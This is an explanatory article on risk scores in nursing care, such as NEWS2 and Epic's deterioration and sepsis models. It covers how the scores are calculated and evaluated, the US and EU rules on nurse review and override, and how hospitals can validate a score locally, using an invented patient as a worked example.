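# Risk scores in nursing care and the requirement that a nurse review them before they guide decisions

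## What a risk score in nursing care is

A risk score is a number, calculated from a patient's data, that estimates the chance of a specific event within a set time. Hospitals use them to estimate the risk of deterioration on the ward, readmission after discharge, death, self-harm and failure to follow treatment. Nurses can calculate some scores on paper. Software in the electronic health record, where staff chart patients' care, calculates others and shows them as a number or a coloured mark beside the patient's name. Nurse review is the safeguard for both kinds. A nurse checks the score against the patient and the record, and accepts or rejects it, before it changes care.

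Software-based risk scores are now common in American hospitals. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) found in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 71% of hospitals had "predictive AI" built into their health record in 2024. The term covers traditional statistical formulas as well as newer methods. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) reported in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that, in the following year's survey, 70% of hospitals used AI to predict how inpatients would fare and 59% used it to identify high-risk outpatients.

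### The four parts of a score

A risk score means little unless the reader knows what event it predicts, over what period, from what data, and what action it should prompt. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes all four for the Epic Deterioration Index, as used at Stanford Hospital. The index comes from the company that leads the American market for health records.

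The event there is any one of four things: a call to the rapid response team (critical-care staff who come to a ward patient who may be getting worse), a transfer to intensive care, a cardiopulmonary arrest, or death in hospital. Stanford tested the index on its ability to predict such events 6 to 18 hours ahead, which is the window. The data are 31 clinical measures from the record. As for the action, when the index reaches 65 on its scale of 0 to 100, the software alerts the patient's nurse and physician, who hold a short structured meeting and go through a checklist. (The 65 is a position on a scale. It does not mean a 65% chance of deterioration.)

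Changing any of the parts changes what the score means. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* describes another deterioration score, eCARTv5, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death within 24 hours. If the rapid response team comes, gives a patient fluids and leaves, that visit counts as an event under Epic's definition but not under eCARTv5's. Two deterioration scores can therefore differ for the same patient even when both work as designed.

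Hospitals most easily neglect the action a score should prompt, because the software runs without one. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* concludes from experience so far that a model is more likely to improve outcomes if it predicts trouble earlier than existing practice and staff can tie it to a specific step, such as ordering antibiotics, than if it produces a number with no clear response.

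### Point scores

Nurses used risk scores long before hospitals had software to calculate them. The Braden Scale estimates the risk of pressure injury, which is damage to skin and tissue from lying or sitting too long in one position. The nurse rates six factors, including moisture, mobility and nutrition, and a low total means high risk. On the Morse Fall Scale, the nurse gives points for factors such as a previous fall, an intravenous line or an unsteady gait, so a high total means high risk. Both are point scores, in which someone adds up points that experts fixed in advance.

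The best-known point score for deterioration is the National Early Warning Score, now in its second version, NEWS2. Hospitals across England's National Health Service use it, and Primary Care Notebook's *National Early Warning Score (NEWS)* notes that the current national sepsis guideline uses its thresholds to grade risk. The scoring rules come from the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). The table shows them alongside readings for an invented patient, Mrs Hall, who is 74, has a chest infection and is receiving extra oxygen through a nasal tube.

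| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | Mrs Hall | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer; 25 or more | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation (Scale 1) | 96% or more | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or less | 95% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | No | | Yes | | Yes | 2 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less; 220 or more | 118 | 0 |
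| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50; 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less; 131 or more | 96 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | | | Newly confused, responds only to voice or pain, or unresponsive | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0; 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less | 37.6 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | | | **6** |

None of Mrs Hall's readings is alarming alone, and a busy person could explain away each one, but the total is harder to dismiss. At a total of 1 to 4, the registered nurse decides whether to watch the patient more closely or call for help. The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) requires the nurse, at a total of 5 or more, to tell the medical team immediately, request an urgent assessment and see that staff repeat the observations at least hourly. A total of 7 or more calls for an emergency assessment by a team with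 critical-care skills. If Mrs Hall became confused overnight, her score would rise by 3 points to 9.

Even this simple sum requires a clinical judgement. Some patients, most of them with chronic lung disease, retain carbon dioxide, and too much oxygen harms them. For these patients, a competent clinician can select a second oxygen scale, with a target of 88–92%. On that scale, Mrs Hall's 95% would score 2 instead of 1, because she would be getting more oxygen than she should, and her total would be 7. The Royal College of Physicians rules out using the score for children under 16 and in pregnancy, and advises caution after spinal cord injury.

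A committee set the points partly by discussion, after reviewing the scores then in use and data on how well they performed. Members of the committee then tested the new score on almost 200,000 sets of observations from over 35,000 admissions to a British hospital. It was better than any of 33 rival scores at distinguishing patients who, within 24 hours, had a cardiac arrest, had an unplanned intensive care admission or died. The developers ran this test themselves and at only one hospital, but later independent studies were also favourable.

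The committee deliberately left out age, urine output and pain. It was not convinced that age deserved separate points, staff do not routinely measure urine output in most patients, and it reasoned that pain usually affects the vital signs anyway. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, which proposes a replacement, criticizes NEWS2 for omitting age, frailty and laboratory results and for producing a large number of false positives.

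### Learned scores

A learned score is a risk score whose formula a computer derived from past patients' records. The developers first choose the event to predict and the time window, then collect records of patients whose outcome they already know. For eCARTv5, these records covered 901,491 admissions to seven hospitals between 2006 and 2022. In the usual method, the developers take the chart data from a given moment (age, vital signs, laboratory values, entries by staff) and mark whether the event followed within the window. The computer starts with a rough formula, predicts an outcome for each record, compares the predictions with what happened, and adjusts the formula to reduce the error. It repeats this until further adjustments no longer improve the predictions.

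The formula can take several shapes. Epic's index belongs to the family called logistic regression. In the simplest member of that family the computer multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results into a sum *s*, and converts the sum into a risk between 0 and 1:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A patient whose sum is −3.2 has a risk of about 4%. If a worrying laboratory result adds 1.1 to the sum, her risk rises to about 11%. The same 1.1 would raise another patient's risk from 50% to 75%, so how much a single finding changes the risk depends on the rest of the chart. eCARTv5 uses a different method, gradient-boosted trees. A tree is a short chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the breathing rate exceeds 24. The computer builds many trees, fits each new one to the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs.

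Point scores and learned scores can be very similar in design. In *Predicting deterioration in general ward using early deterioration indicator*, Ghosh, Yang and colleagues (2016) used a computer to draw a risk curve for each of six inputs: heart rate, systolic blood pressure, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature and age. Their score was the sum of the six values read from the curves. This is much the same design as NEWS, except that the values came from data rather than a committee and the score includes age, which NEWS leaves out. They built the score on 11,864 ward stays and tested it on 2,418 others. Developers test on separate records because a formula can fit chance patterns in the records used to build it and then do worse on new patients.

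Once the hospital installs the score, the software repeatedly recalculates it from the latest chart entries. Epic's index does this every 15 minutes. The score changes when the chart changes, but the formula usually stays the same until someone installs a new version. *Artificial intelligence in nursing* (Douthit, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) describes tools for falls and pressure injury that may also change how they calculate, and contrasts them with traditional tools that use a few variables from a single point in time.

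Anyone reviewing a NEWS2 score can redo the sum and find the entry that contributed most to it. Epic, however, had not published the structure of its index or how it trained it when a rival team described the index in *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*. Some learned scores partly address this problem. *Transforming clinical data into wisdom* (Cato, McGrow and Rossetti, 2020) describes CONCERN, a deterioration score shown as green, yellow or red on the patient list. A click opens a page with the main factors behind the current level.

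Learning a score's formula from data doesn't guarantee a better score. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared scores across 362,926 patient encounters. eCART, which uses AI, outperformed NEWS, which doesn't, but NEWS outperformed two other AI scores, including Epic's.

### Five kinds of score

Nurses meet five main kinds. The entries below are typical; any given product may differ, and a reviewer should find out how.

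| Kind | Typical window | Typical inputs | Who sees it | What it should prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | Next 6 to 24 hours | Vital signs, laboratory results, age, nurses' charting | Bedside nurse, ward physician, sometimes the rapid response team | Assessment at the bedside, closer observation, a call for help |
| Readmission | 30 days after discharge | Diagnoses, earlier admissions, length of stay, medicines | Discharge nurse, case manager | Teaching before discharge, a follow-up call, an early appointment |
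| Mortality | The current stay, or the next month to a year | Age, diagnoses, laboratory results, recent admissions | Physician, palliative care team, sometimes the ward nurse | A conversation about what the patient wants from care |
| Self-harm | The next month to a year | Earlier self-harm, psychiatric diagnoses, medicines, emergency visits | Mental health staff, emergency nurses | A full assessment in person, a safety plan |
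| Nonadherence | The next appointment, or the next few months | Missed appointments, late prescription refills | Scheduling staff, clinic or discharge nurse | A reminder, help with transport, a question about cost or side effects |

A score's name only roughly describes the event it predicts, because developers have to use outcomes that the records contain. A readmission score commonly predicts return to hospital for any cause, as the models in *Prediction of 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmissions* do, so a prediction of readmission counts as correct even if a patient treated for heart failure comes back with a broken wrist.

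Nonadherence scores match their name less closely. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* tested a score that scheduling software generates at 12 community clinics in north Texas. The study counted a missed appointment as the event and put every other outcome in the opposite group, including visits that the patient cancelled and visits where the patient left before being seen. By that definition, a patient who cancels every appointment never has the event. The score also doesn't measure whether patients take their medication.

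The period a risk score covers also depends on the action it is meant to guide. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes a model that the University of California, Davis health system built to find people who might benefit from a care manager. Care management is slow work, so the model predicts hospital admissions and emergency visits over the following 12 months. That prediction would not help a bedside nurse decide what to do during a night shift.

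### How often the flags are right

With most risk scores, the software flags the patient or sends an alert when the score reaches or exceeds a threshold. Suppose a hospital applies a deterioration score to 1,000 patients, and 40 of them later deteriorate.

| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 96 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 864 | 880 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

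**Sensitivity** is the share of patients with the event whom the score flagged beforehand, here 24 of 40, or 60%. **Specificity** is the share of patients without the event whom the score left unflagged, here 864 of 960, or 90%. But the nurse receives alerts only for the flagged patients, shown in the top row of the table. The share of these patients who go on to have the event is the **positive predictive value** (PPV), here 24 of 120, or 20%, which means four false alarms for every true one.

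People often confuse specificity with positive predictive value (PPV). Even the NEWS2 report explains specificity as how often a trigger predicts serious deterioration, which is closer to PPV. A reviewer should not take "90% specific" to mean that 90% of a score's alerts are right.

A score with a PPV of 20% can still be useful. A flagged patient in this example is five times as likely to deteriorate as the average patient, whose risk is 4%, and a nurse may think one early rescue justifies four unnecessary checks. The unflagged row needs as much attention, since it includes 16 patients who deteriorated without being flagged. Vendors like to give overall "accuracy", but that figure doesn't show any of this. The score is correct for 888 patients in 1,000, while a score that never flagged anybody would be correct for 960.

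The PPV also depends on how common the event is. In general,

PPV = (sensitivity × event rate) / (sensitivity × event rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − event rate))

Clinical deterioration affects about 2% of American inpatient admissions, according to *Factors underpinning the performance of implemented artificial intelligence-based patient deterioration prediction systems*. At that rate, or 20 events per 1,000 patients, a score with the same sensitivity and specificity catches 12 events and raises 98 false flags, so its PPV falls to about 11%. For an event that affects 1 patient in 1,000, the PPV falls to about 0.6%, or roughly 170 flags for each true one. The PPV falls because nearly all the patients scored will not have the event, and the score still wrongly flags 10% of them. The same arithmetic lowers the PPV of any score for a rare outcome, and of a score that a hospital moves from a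 sick population to a healthier one.

Two further measures describe the score as a whole, without using a threshold. The **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the event scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. In the example, pairing each patient who deteriorated with each who did not gives 40 × 960 = 38,400 pairs. An AUROC of 0.80 would mean that the patient who deteriorated had the higher score in 30,720 of them. The AUROC depends only on the order of patients' scores, so it does not measure how many alerts a nurse will get or how many will be false.

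**Calibration** is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. In a well-calibrated score, about 20 in 100 patients given a 20% risk have the event. A score can have a good AUROC and poor calibration. If a programming error halved every predicted risk, the order of the patients and the AUROC would stay the same, but a patient with a true risk of 20% would appear on the screen at 10%. Calibration matters most when staff read the number itself, as they might before a conversation about prognosis.

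### What the score leaves out

A calibrated risk of 20% means that about 20 in 100 patients with similar records had the event. Two patients with the same entries in their records get the same score, even if one is sitting up reading a newspaper and the other is grey and sweating.

The score also depends on what staff have recorded. *Discrimination of the National Early Warning Score* reconstructed NEWS from emergency department records that did not show who was on oxygen, so it had to give every patient 0 points for that item and called the result incomplete. On a ward the same gap can pass unnoticed, because a missing entry can look the same as a normal reading in a point score. If nobody charts that Mrs Hall is on oxygen, her total drops from 6 to 4 and no longer requires an urgent assessment.

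A risk score can also look current when the data behind it are old. Nurses usually take the vital signs for NEWS once a shift, according to *Developing a real-time detection tool and an early warning score*. Software that recalculates the score every 15 minutes may therefore use the same vital signs 32 times in an eight-hour shift, and the time stamp beside the score will be recent each time.

CONCERN's developers tried to include nurses' own worry in the risk score. As Cato and colleagues explain, the software analyses patterns in nurses' notes, flowsheet entries and medication records as a proxy for concern about the patient. Because it relies on the chart, it misses the worry of a nurse who has had no time to document anything. The score may also reinforce itself, since a high score can lead to extra checks, and models that count such checks as a sign of danger may then raise it further.

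A low risk score can falsely reassure staff, and the tendency to accept such reassurance is called automation bias. Under the Royal College of Physicians' guidance for NEWS2, a professional who is worried enough to escalate care should do so whatever the score. When the score seems too high, a more senior clinician decides whether to act on it, and staff should record any reason for not doing so in the notes.

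## What the rules require before a score is used

Nursing bodies and regulators often ask for a "human in the loop" when software helps guide care. The phrase can mean any of four demands. Suppose a learned score marks Mrs Hall, the patient with the chest infection, as high risk. Review means a nurse checks the score against Mrs Hall's condition and record before it changes her care. Override means a clinician may decline to follow the score. Seeing the basis means the clinician can find out what data and reasoning produced it. The fourth demand is that nobody makes a decision about her on the score alone.

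A hospital can meet one of these requirements and fail the rest. Nurses who are free to override any alert may never look at a patient rated low risk, because she triggers no alert. A page listing the main factors behind a score helps only people who open it. A manager who combines a score with the number of empty beds isn't relying on the score alone, but may still decide without anyone having examined the patient.

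None of the nursing statements or federal rules described below explicitly requires a nurse to review each risk score before it changes care. A hospital with such a policy combines a nurse's duty to assess patients, a device law aimed at software developers and a ban on discrimination, and adds its own procedure.

| Demand | Where it comes from | Who has to meet it | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
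| A nurse reviews the score before it changes care | Professional accountability, hospital policy, a few state laws on clinicians' use of AI | Nurses and their employers | Licensing law binds nurses to competent practice; professional statements have no legal force of their own |
| A clinician can override the score | US device law, nursing statements, the EU's AI Act | Developers and hospitals | Indirectly in the US; in the EU from December 2027 at the earliest |
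| A clinician can see the basis of the score | US device law and, until 28 December 2026, US certification rules for record software | Developers | Under device law, only as a condition for escaping regulation |
| No decision rests on the score alone | EU data protection law; US device law comes close | In the EU, the organization that decides and sometimes the one that scores | Yes in the EU, with exceptions |

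### The nurse's accountability

The American Nurses Association's *The Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (2022) states that software supplements a nurse's knowledge and skill and does not replace them. Nurses stay accountable for their practice "even in instances of system or technology failure", a phrase from the association's code of ethics. A low score would therefore not excuse a nurse who missed Mrs Hall's decline.

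The association's statement is not law, because the association does not license nurses. South Carolina's licensing agency has a copy on its website, but that doesn't make it a rule. State boards of nursing can discipline a nurse they license for inadequate assessment, whatever software the hospital uses. A nurse who reduces Mrs Hall's care because of a score she never checked could therefore be disciplined, even if no rule about AI applies.

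After a meeting of nursing leaders in April 2026, the American Nurses Association (2026) listed unclear accountability and liability among the significant risks of AI. In *ANA Releases Landmark Consensus Report on Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice*, Pennic (2026) reports that the participants wanted nurses to be the final authority in all care decisions. Taken literally, this goes too far, since physicians order much of the treatment on a ward. It is more useful to read it as meaning that software should not have the last word. Pennic also reports a fear that nurses' licences will be affected when decisions influenced by AI turn out badly. The fear is reasonable, because a nurse may have to answer for a score from a vendor's software that her hospital bought, without having been given time to check it.

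The American Academy of Nursing's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, which the academy's board approved in February 2026, recommends requiring human-in-the-loop standards in all AI governance and organizational policies. The recommendation suggests that this requirement was not already in place.

Two other bodies have addressed AI more generally. The International Council of Nurses says in its code of ethics, revised in 2021, that nurses should make sure AI supports human relationships in care and does not replace them. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025, covering governance, monitoring, bias and staff training.

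### State laws

According to the American Academy of Nursing, 38 states adopted around 100 AI measures in 2025, but neither of the two it highlights for nursing deals with risk scores. Oregon's 2025 law prohibits non-human entities from using nursing titles. Utah's law requires people in licensed occupations to disclose generative AI before they use it to communicate with a patient.

Texas Senate Bill 1188, passed in 2025, allows a health care practitioner to use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment from a patient's record only if the practitioner reviews the records that the AI creates. The law doesn't single out nurses, and it is unclear whether a risk score counts as such a record. An Illinois law passed the same year requires a licensed professional to review and approve any therapy treatment plan that AI generates. A hospital in another state needs to check that state's law every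 year.

### Seeing the basis of a score

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, an American federal law, uses the words "independently review" in setting out which software counts as a medical device. Software does not count as one if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements. It must work from medical information, such as a diagnosis or a laboratory result. It must support a health professional's decision with recommendations. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

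The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its interpretation of this law in January 2026. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026) counts registered nurses and licensed practical nurses as health professionals, so the software's explanation has to make sense to them if they are the intended users. These conditions apply to the software, so a nurse who ignores the explanation breaks no device law. The guidance is a nonbinding interpretation of a binding statute.

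FDA recommends that developers give users several kinds of information, whether or not the formula is a trade secret:

- the purpose of the software, and the users and patients it is meant for
- the data it needs, and how staff should obtain them
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested it, and on which patients
- for the individual patient, anything that affects the result, such as missing or unexpected values

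The last item matters most at the bedside, because it would show Mrs Hall's nurse that nobody had charted her oxygen.

In one of FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The task is not urgent, and the developer trained the software on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. FDA still classes it as a device because users cannot tell exactly which data it considers, whether the developer kept the test cases separate from the training cases, or which variables drove a particular recommendation. A hospital could ask any vendor of a risk score about the same three things.

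Urgent decisions are treated differently. FDA reasons that a professional who must act quickly is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, so software for time-critical decisions cannot meet the last condition, however well the developer explains it. The 2022 version of the guidance had the same limit under a different condition. As Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out, the move left the agency's overall approach unchanged, and the agency has still not explained when a decision becomes time-critical. Its examples give some idea:

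| What the software does | How FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Estimates the risk of death within 90 days and one year of a lung transplant, to help with planning | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation | Device |
| Predicts future heart and circulatory events from blood pressure, weight, smoking and a blood test | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
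| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Device |
| Analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings and alerts staff to deterioration | Device |
| Predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings such as heart rate and oxygen level | Device |

Most machine-learned deterioration scores that send alerts resemble the devices in this table. Hospitals should also be careful with readmission scores that use readings from patients' homes, given the heart failure example. NEWS2 software is harder to classify because routine vital signs taken at separate times generally do not count as a pattern, but a total of 7 calls for an emergency response.

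A score that counts as a device is still legal, but its manufacturer has to meet whatever device requirements apply, which can include getting the agency's clearance before sale. For urgent scores, federal law relies on oversight of the product because the user may not have time to review the reasoning. The nurse should still check the patient, since she can see whether Mrs Hall is struggling to breathe even though she can't audit a formula during an emergency. A score that falls outside the device rules is not safer for that reason, since the agency may never have examined it.

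### Less information from record vendors

A separate federal programme certifies electronic health record software. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) describes the programme's "AI model card" requirement, under which developers had to supply detailed source information about any predictive tool that came with their certified software. According to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*, the aim was to give clinical users a consistent minimum of information for judging whether an algorithm was fair, valid and safe.

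That requirement ends on 28 December 2026. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the final rule removes all the source information requirements and the developers' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association had asked the government to keep the existing requirements. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) notes that developers may still owe customers this information under contracts, device rules or discrimination law. A hospital that wants to keep receiving model cards should therefore require them in its contract.

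Nurses disagree about how much they need to see of how a system works. Pennic reports that participants in the April 2026 meeting considered opaque "black box" systems incompatible with professional accountability. But in 2022 the American Nurses Association had itself called expectations of transparency "unrealistic" where vendors protect their algorithms as trade secrets. *The ethics of non-explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), an article for clinical nurses, defends using systems that nobody can fully explain if hospitals validate the outcomes, share accountability and communicate clearly with patients.

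The disagreement is smaller when "the basis" is separated into the formula and the patient's data. No nurse can work through hundreds of decision trees by hand, so evidence that the score works on similar patients is a fair substitute for checking the formula. But the nurse still needs to know which of Mrs Hall's readings the software used and when they were taken.

### The power to override

American device law also protects a clinician's freedom to disagree, but only by limiting how the software is designed. To stay outside the device category, a product must not be intended to replace or direct a professional's judgement. FDA accepts software that lists options, ranked or unranked, but generally not software that gives a specific directive. It makes an exception when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

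These rules don't stop a hospital from ordering its staff to follow an alert, so some unions negotiate over discipline for overrides. The American Academy of Nursing warns that nurses may suffer moral distress when a recommendation conflicts with their judgement, and wants clear routes for escalating such conflicts. Participants at a nursing AI summit held by NAIIC asked for clear protocols for when the output differs from the bedside assessment.

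Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital could choose nurses, but the Act does not require it to.

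These duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, which include emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Decisions that rest on the score alone

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but they are narrower for health data.

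A risk score may fall under this article even when someone else decides what to do with it. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar case in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated the chance that a woman would repay a loan, and a lender had turned her down. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

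The case was about credit and applies to hospitals only by analogy. Suppose a vendor's readmission score determines who gets a follow-up call, and a nurse approves the list every morning without opening any records. Under the court's reasoning, a score looks more like a decision the more closely staff follow it, so the vendor could not safely rely on the nurse's approval to keep its score outside Article 22.

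The closest American wording is the device law's condition that professionals not "rely primarily" on a recommendation. That condition concerns the developer's intent and gives the patient no comparable right. For self-harm, England's guideline body NICE goes further than any of these rules by telling staff not to use risk tools to decide who is offered treatment.

### Scores that work less well for some patients

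Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination based on race, color, national origin, age, disability or sex in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applied this to "patient care decision support tools". Crowell's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that the term includes paper flowcharts as well as software. An old point score such as the Morse Fall Scale therefore appears to be covered too. The rule is limited to tools for clinical decisions, so a missed-appointment score that a clinic uses only to plan bookings may fall outside it.

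The rule is aimed at tools whose inputs measure a protected characteristic, such as age, which many machine-learned deterioration scores use. According to the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*, hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify these tools and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. Hospitals had to comply by 1 May 2025.

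LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* (2026) reports that a federal court struck down gender identity provisions in the rule in October 2025. HHS (2026), the department responsible for the rule, announced that the core protections remain in effect. How actively it will enforce the duty on decision tools is uncertain. The American College of Radiology noted that the department had reorganized and taken several compliance resources offline.

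Nurse review is a weak defence against this kind of error. The American Academy of Nursing describes a widely used algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their health costs. Because Black patients had received less care, they cost less, and the algorithm gave them the same risk level as White patients who were less sick. A nurse checking one patient at a time would have had little chance of noticing this. The error showed only when researchers compared groups, so the hospital has to make that comparison.

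### Does review delay help?

The rules and statements give overlapping reasons for restricting unreviewed scores. Someone has to be accountable for the decision, a nurse may know things that nobody has charted, and scores can be wrong, more often for some groups than for others. FDA adds that automation bias leads people both to follow bad advice and to fail to act when nothing prompts them.

One objection to requiring review is that it takes time a deteriorating patient may not have. If Mrs Hall's nurse is busy with another patient, an alert that must wait for the nurse's approval is worse than one that goes straight to a doctor. Review also takes nurses away from other work. The American Nurses Association lists the mental burden of poorly implemented tools among its concerns, and the American Academy of Nursing warns that alerting systems can shift unnoticed work onto nurses. Urgency also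 weakens the review, since the FDA says people are more prone to automation bias when they have no time to consider other information.

This is a good argument against making every alert wait for review, but a poor one for using scores unreviewed in general, because the harm depends on whether a score leads to more care or less. When a high score brings help that the patient turns out not to need, the result is an unnecessary visit. Some hospitals accept this and let the software call the rapid response team automatically, though the visits add up when most flags are false alarms. But a patient who wrongly gets less care may have nobody nearby when she gets worse. A sensible policy would let the software call for help before a nurse reviews the score, but require review before a score is used to reduce care.

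### A score that would lower a patient's observation level

Two days after Mrs Hall's admission, nurses are checking her every four hours. Her learned score drops into its lowest band, and the software proposes a check every twelve hours.

If the nurse takes an hour to get to the proposal, Mrs Hall stays on her present schedule, so the objection about delay is very weak here. The danger is that the nurse will accept the proposal too easily. Fewer checks would give the software fewer readings, and so less chance to correct a mistake.

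The software's legal position depends partly on how the hospital sets it up. If the screen shows the score, the data behind it and a choice of observation schedules, there is a reasonable case that the product falls outside the device rules, provided it doesn't analyse a pattern of repeated readings. If the software changes the schedule by itself, it replaces the nurse's judgement, and that case largely disappears. In the EU, Article 22 might also apply to an automatic change, since less observation of a sick patient could well count as a significant effect. Giving the nurse a button to approve the change would help only if she checks the change before approving it.

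So the nurse goes to see Mrs Hall, who is awake and says she feels a little better. Her pulse, blood pressure and temperature now score 0 on NEWS2. She is breathing 22 times a minute, which scores 2, and her oxygen saturation is 95%, which scores 1. The chart shows a total of 3. But the last set of observations recorded her as breathing room air, and the oxygen tube is still in her nose. With the 2 points for extra oxygen, her total is 5, high enough to require an urgent assessment and hourly checks. The nurse corrects the chart, rejects the proposal, records why and calls the medical team.

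## Checking a score on the hospital's own patients

Mrs Hall's nurse found one wrong entry for one patient. That could not show her whether the score is usually right on her ward, which takes hundreds of patients and a record of what happened to them. The hospital has to make that check, and it should do so before anyone relies on the score. Local validation, as the check is known, goes roughly like this:

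1. Write down the event, the time window and the patients the score is for, along with the results that would stop the launch.
2. Run the score silently, so that the software calculates and stores it but staff don't see it.
3. Remove predictions that the software made after the event, or after staff had begun to treat it.
4. Calculate the AUROC, sensitivity, PPV and calibration.
5. Repeat the calculations for each ward, and by age, sex, race and language.
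6. Compare the score with a point score such as NEWS2, and with what staff already notice unaided.
7. Test again when the patients, the software or the charting changes.

Analysts can do the arithmetic, but they need nurses' help with several of the decisions. A nurse may know that her ward tends to chart oxygen late, or that the six o'clock observations often go into the record at eight, and either habit could distort the test.

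### How Epic's scores did outside the company

The best evidence that hospitals need this check comes from studies of Epic's scores, which many hospitals already have. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 studies covering more than 2.3 million patients at 34 sites, and pooled the results for the five scores that more than one study had tested. The table compares their results with the figures in Epic's own documents.

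| Epic score | Studies | Pooled AUROC | Lowest and highest result | Epic's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 7 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis | 3 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Readmission | 5 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 | 0.73 |
| End-of-life care | 3 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.77 |

Epic's deterioration figure holds up well on average. The readmission gap is small, but the other three are large. Part of the end-of-life gap probably arises because two of the three studies tested only people with cancer, and ranking patients by risk is harder when all of them are seriously ill. The third study followed 215,731 older adults and found 0.82, still well below 0.89.

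The range of results matters more to a hospital than the average. The same readmission score reached 0.76 at one hospital in North Carolina and 0.51, about as good as guessing, among patients receiving intravenous antibiotics after discharge. Patel and colleagues warn that scores may perform worse than their averages suggest, since researchers may be less likely to publish poor results. They could not pool calibration because most of the studies did not report it.

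Epic replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the studies tested its first-generation models. Some current models let a hospital adjust the formula to its own patients, and Epic said the paper's advice to validate locally matched its own guidance to customers. The reply is fair, and the newer sepsis model is clearly better. But more than 100 organizations were still using the original sepsis model in August 2025, so the old results still applied to software in use. A reviewer should find out which version the hospital runs before quoting any figures for it.

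### Fixing the event and running silently

The same score can look excellent or only decent on the same patients, depending on how the event is defined. For *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) silently ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Boston-based health system. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. No single test confirms it, so researchers identify cases from combinations of orders, treatments and laboratory results. The team applied three common definitions of sepsis to 198,494 hospital visits.

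| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and building models | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

Anyone who can choose the definition afterwards could report 0.94. The hospital should therefore define the event in writing first, and choose a definition that matches how it wants staff to respond to the alert.

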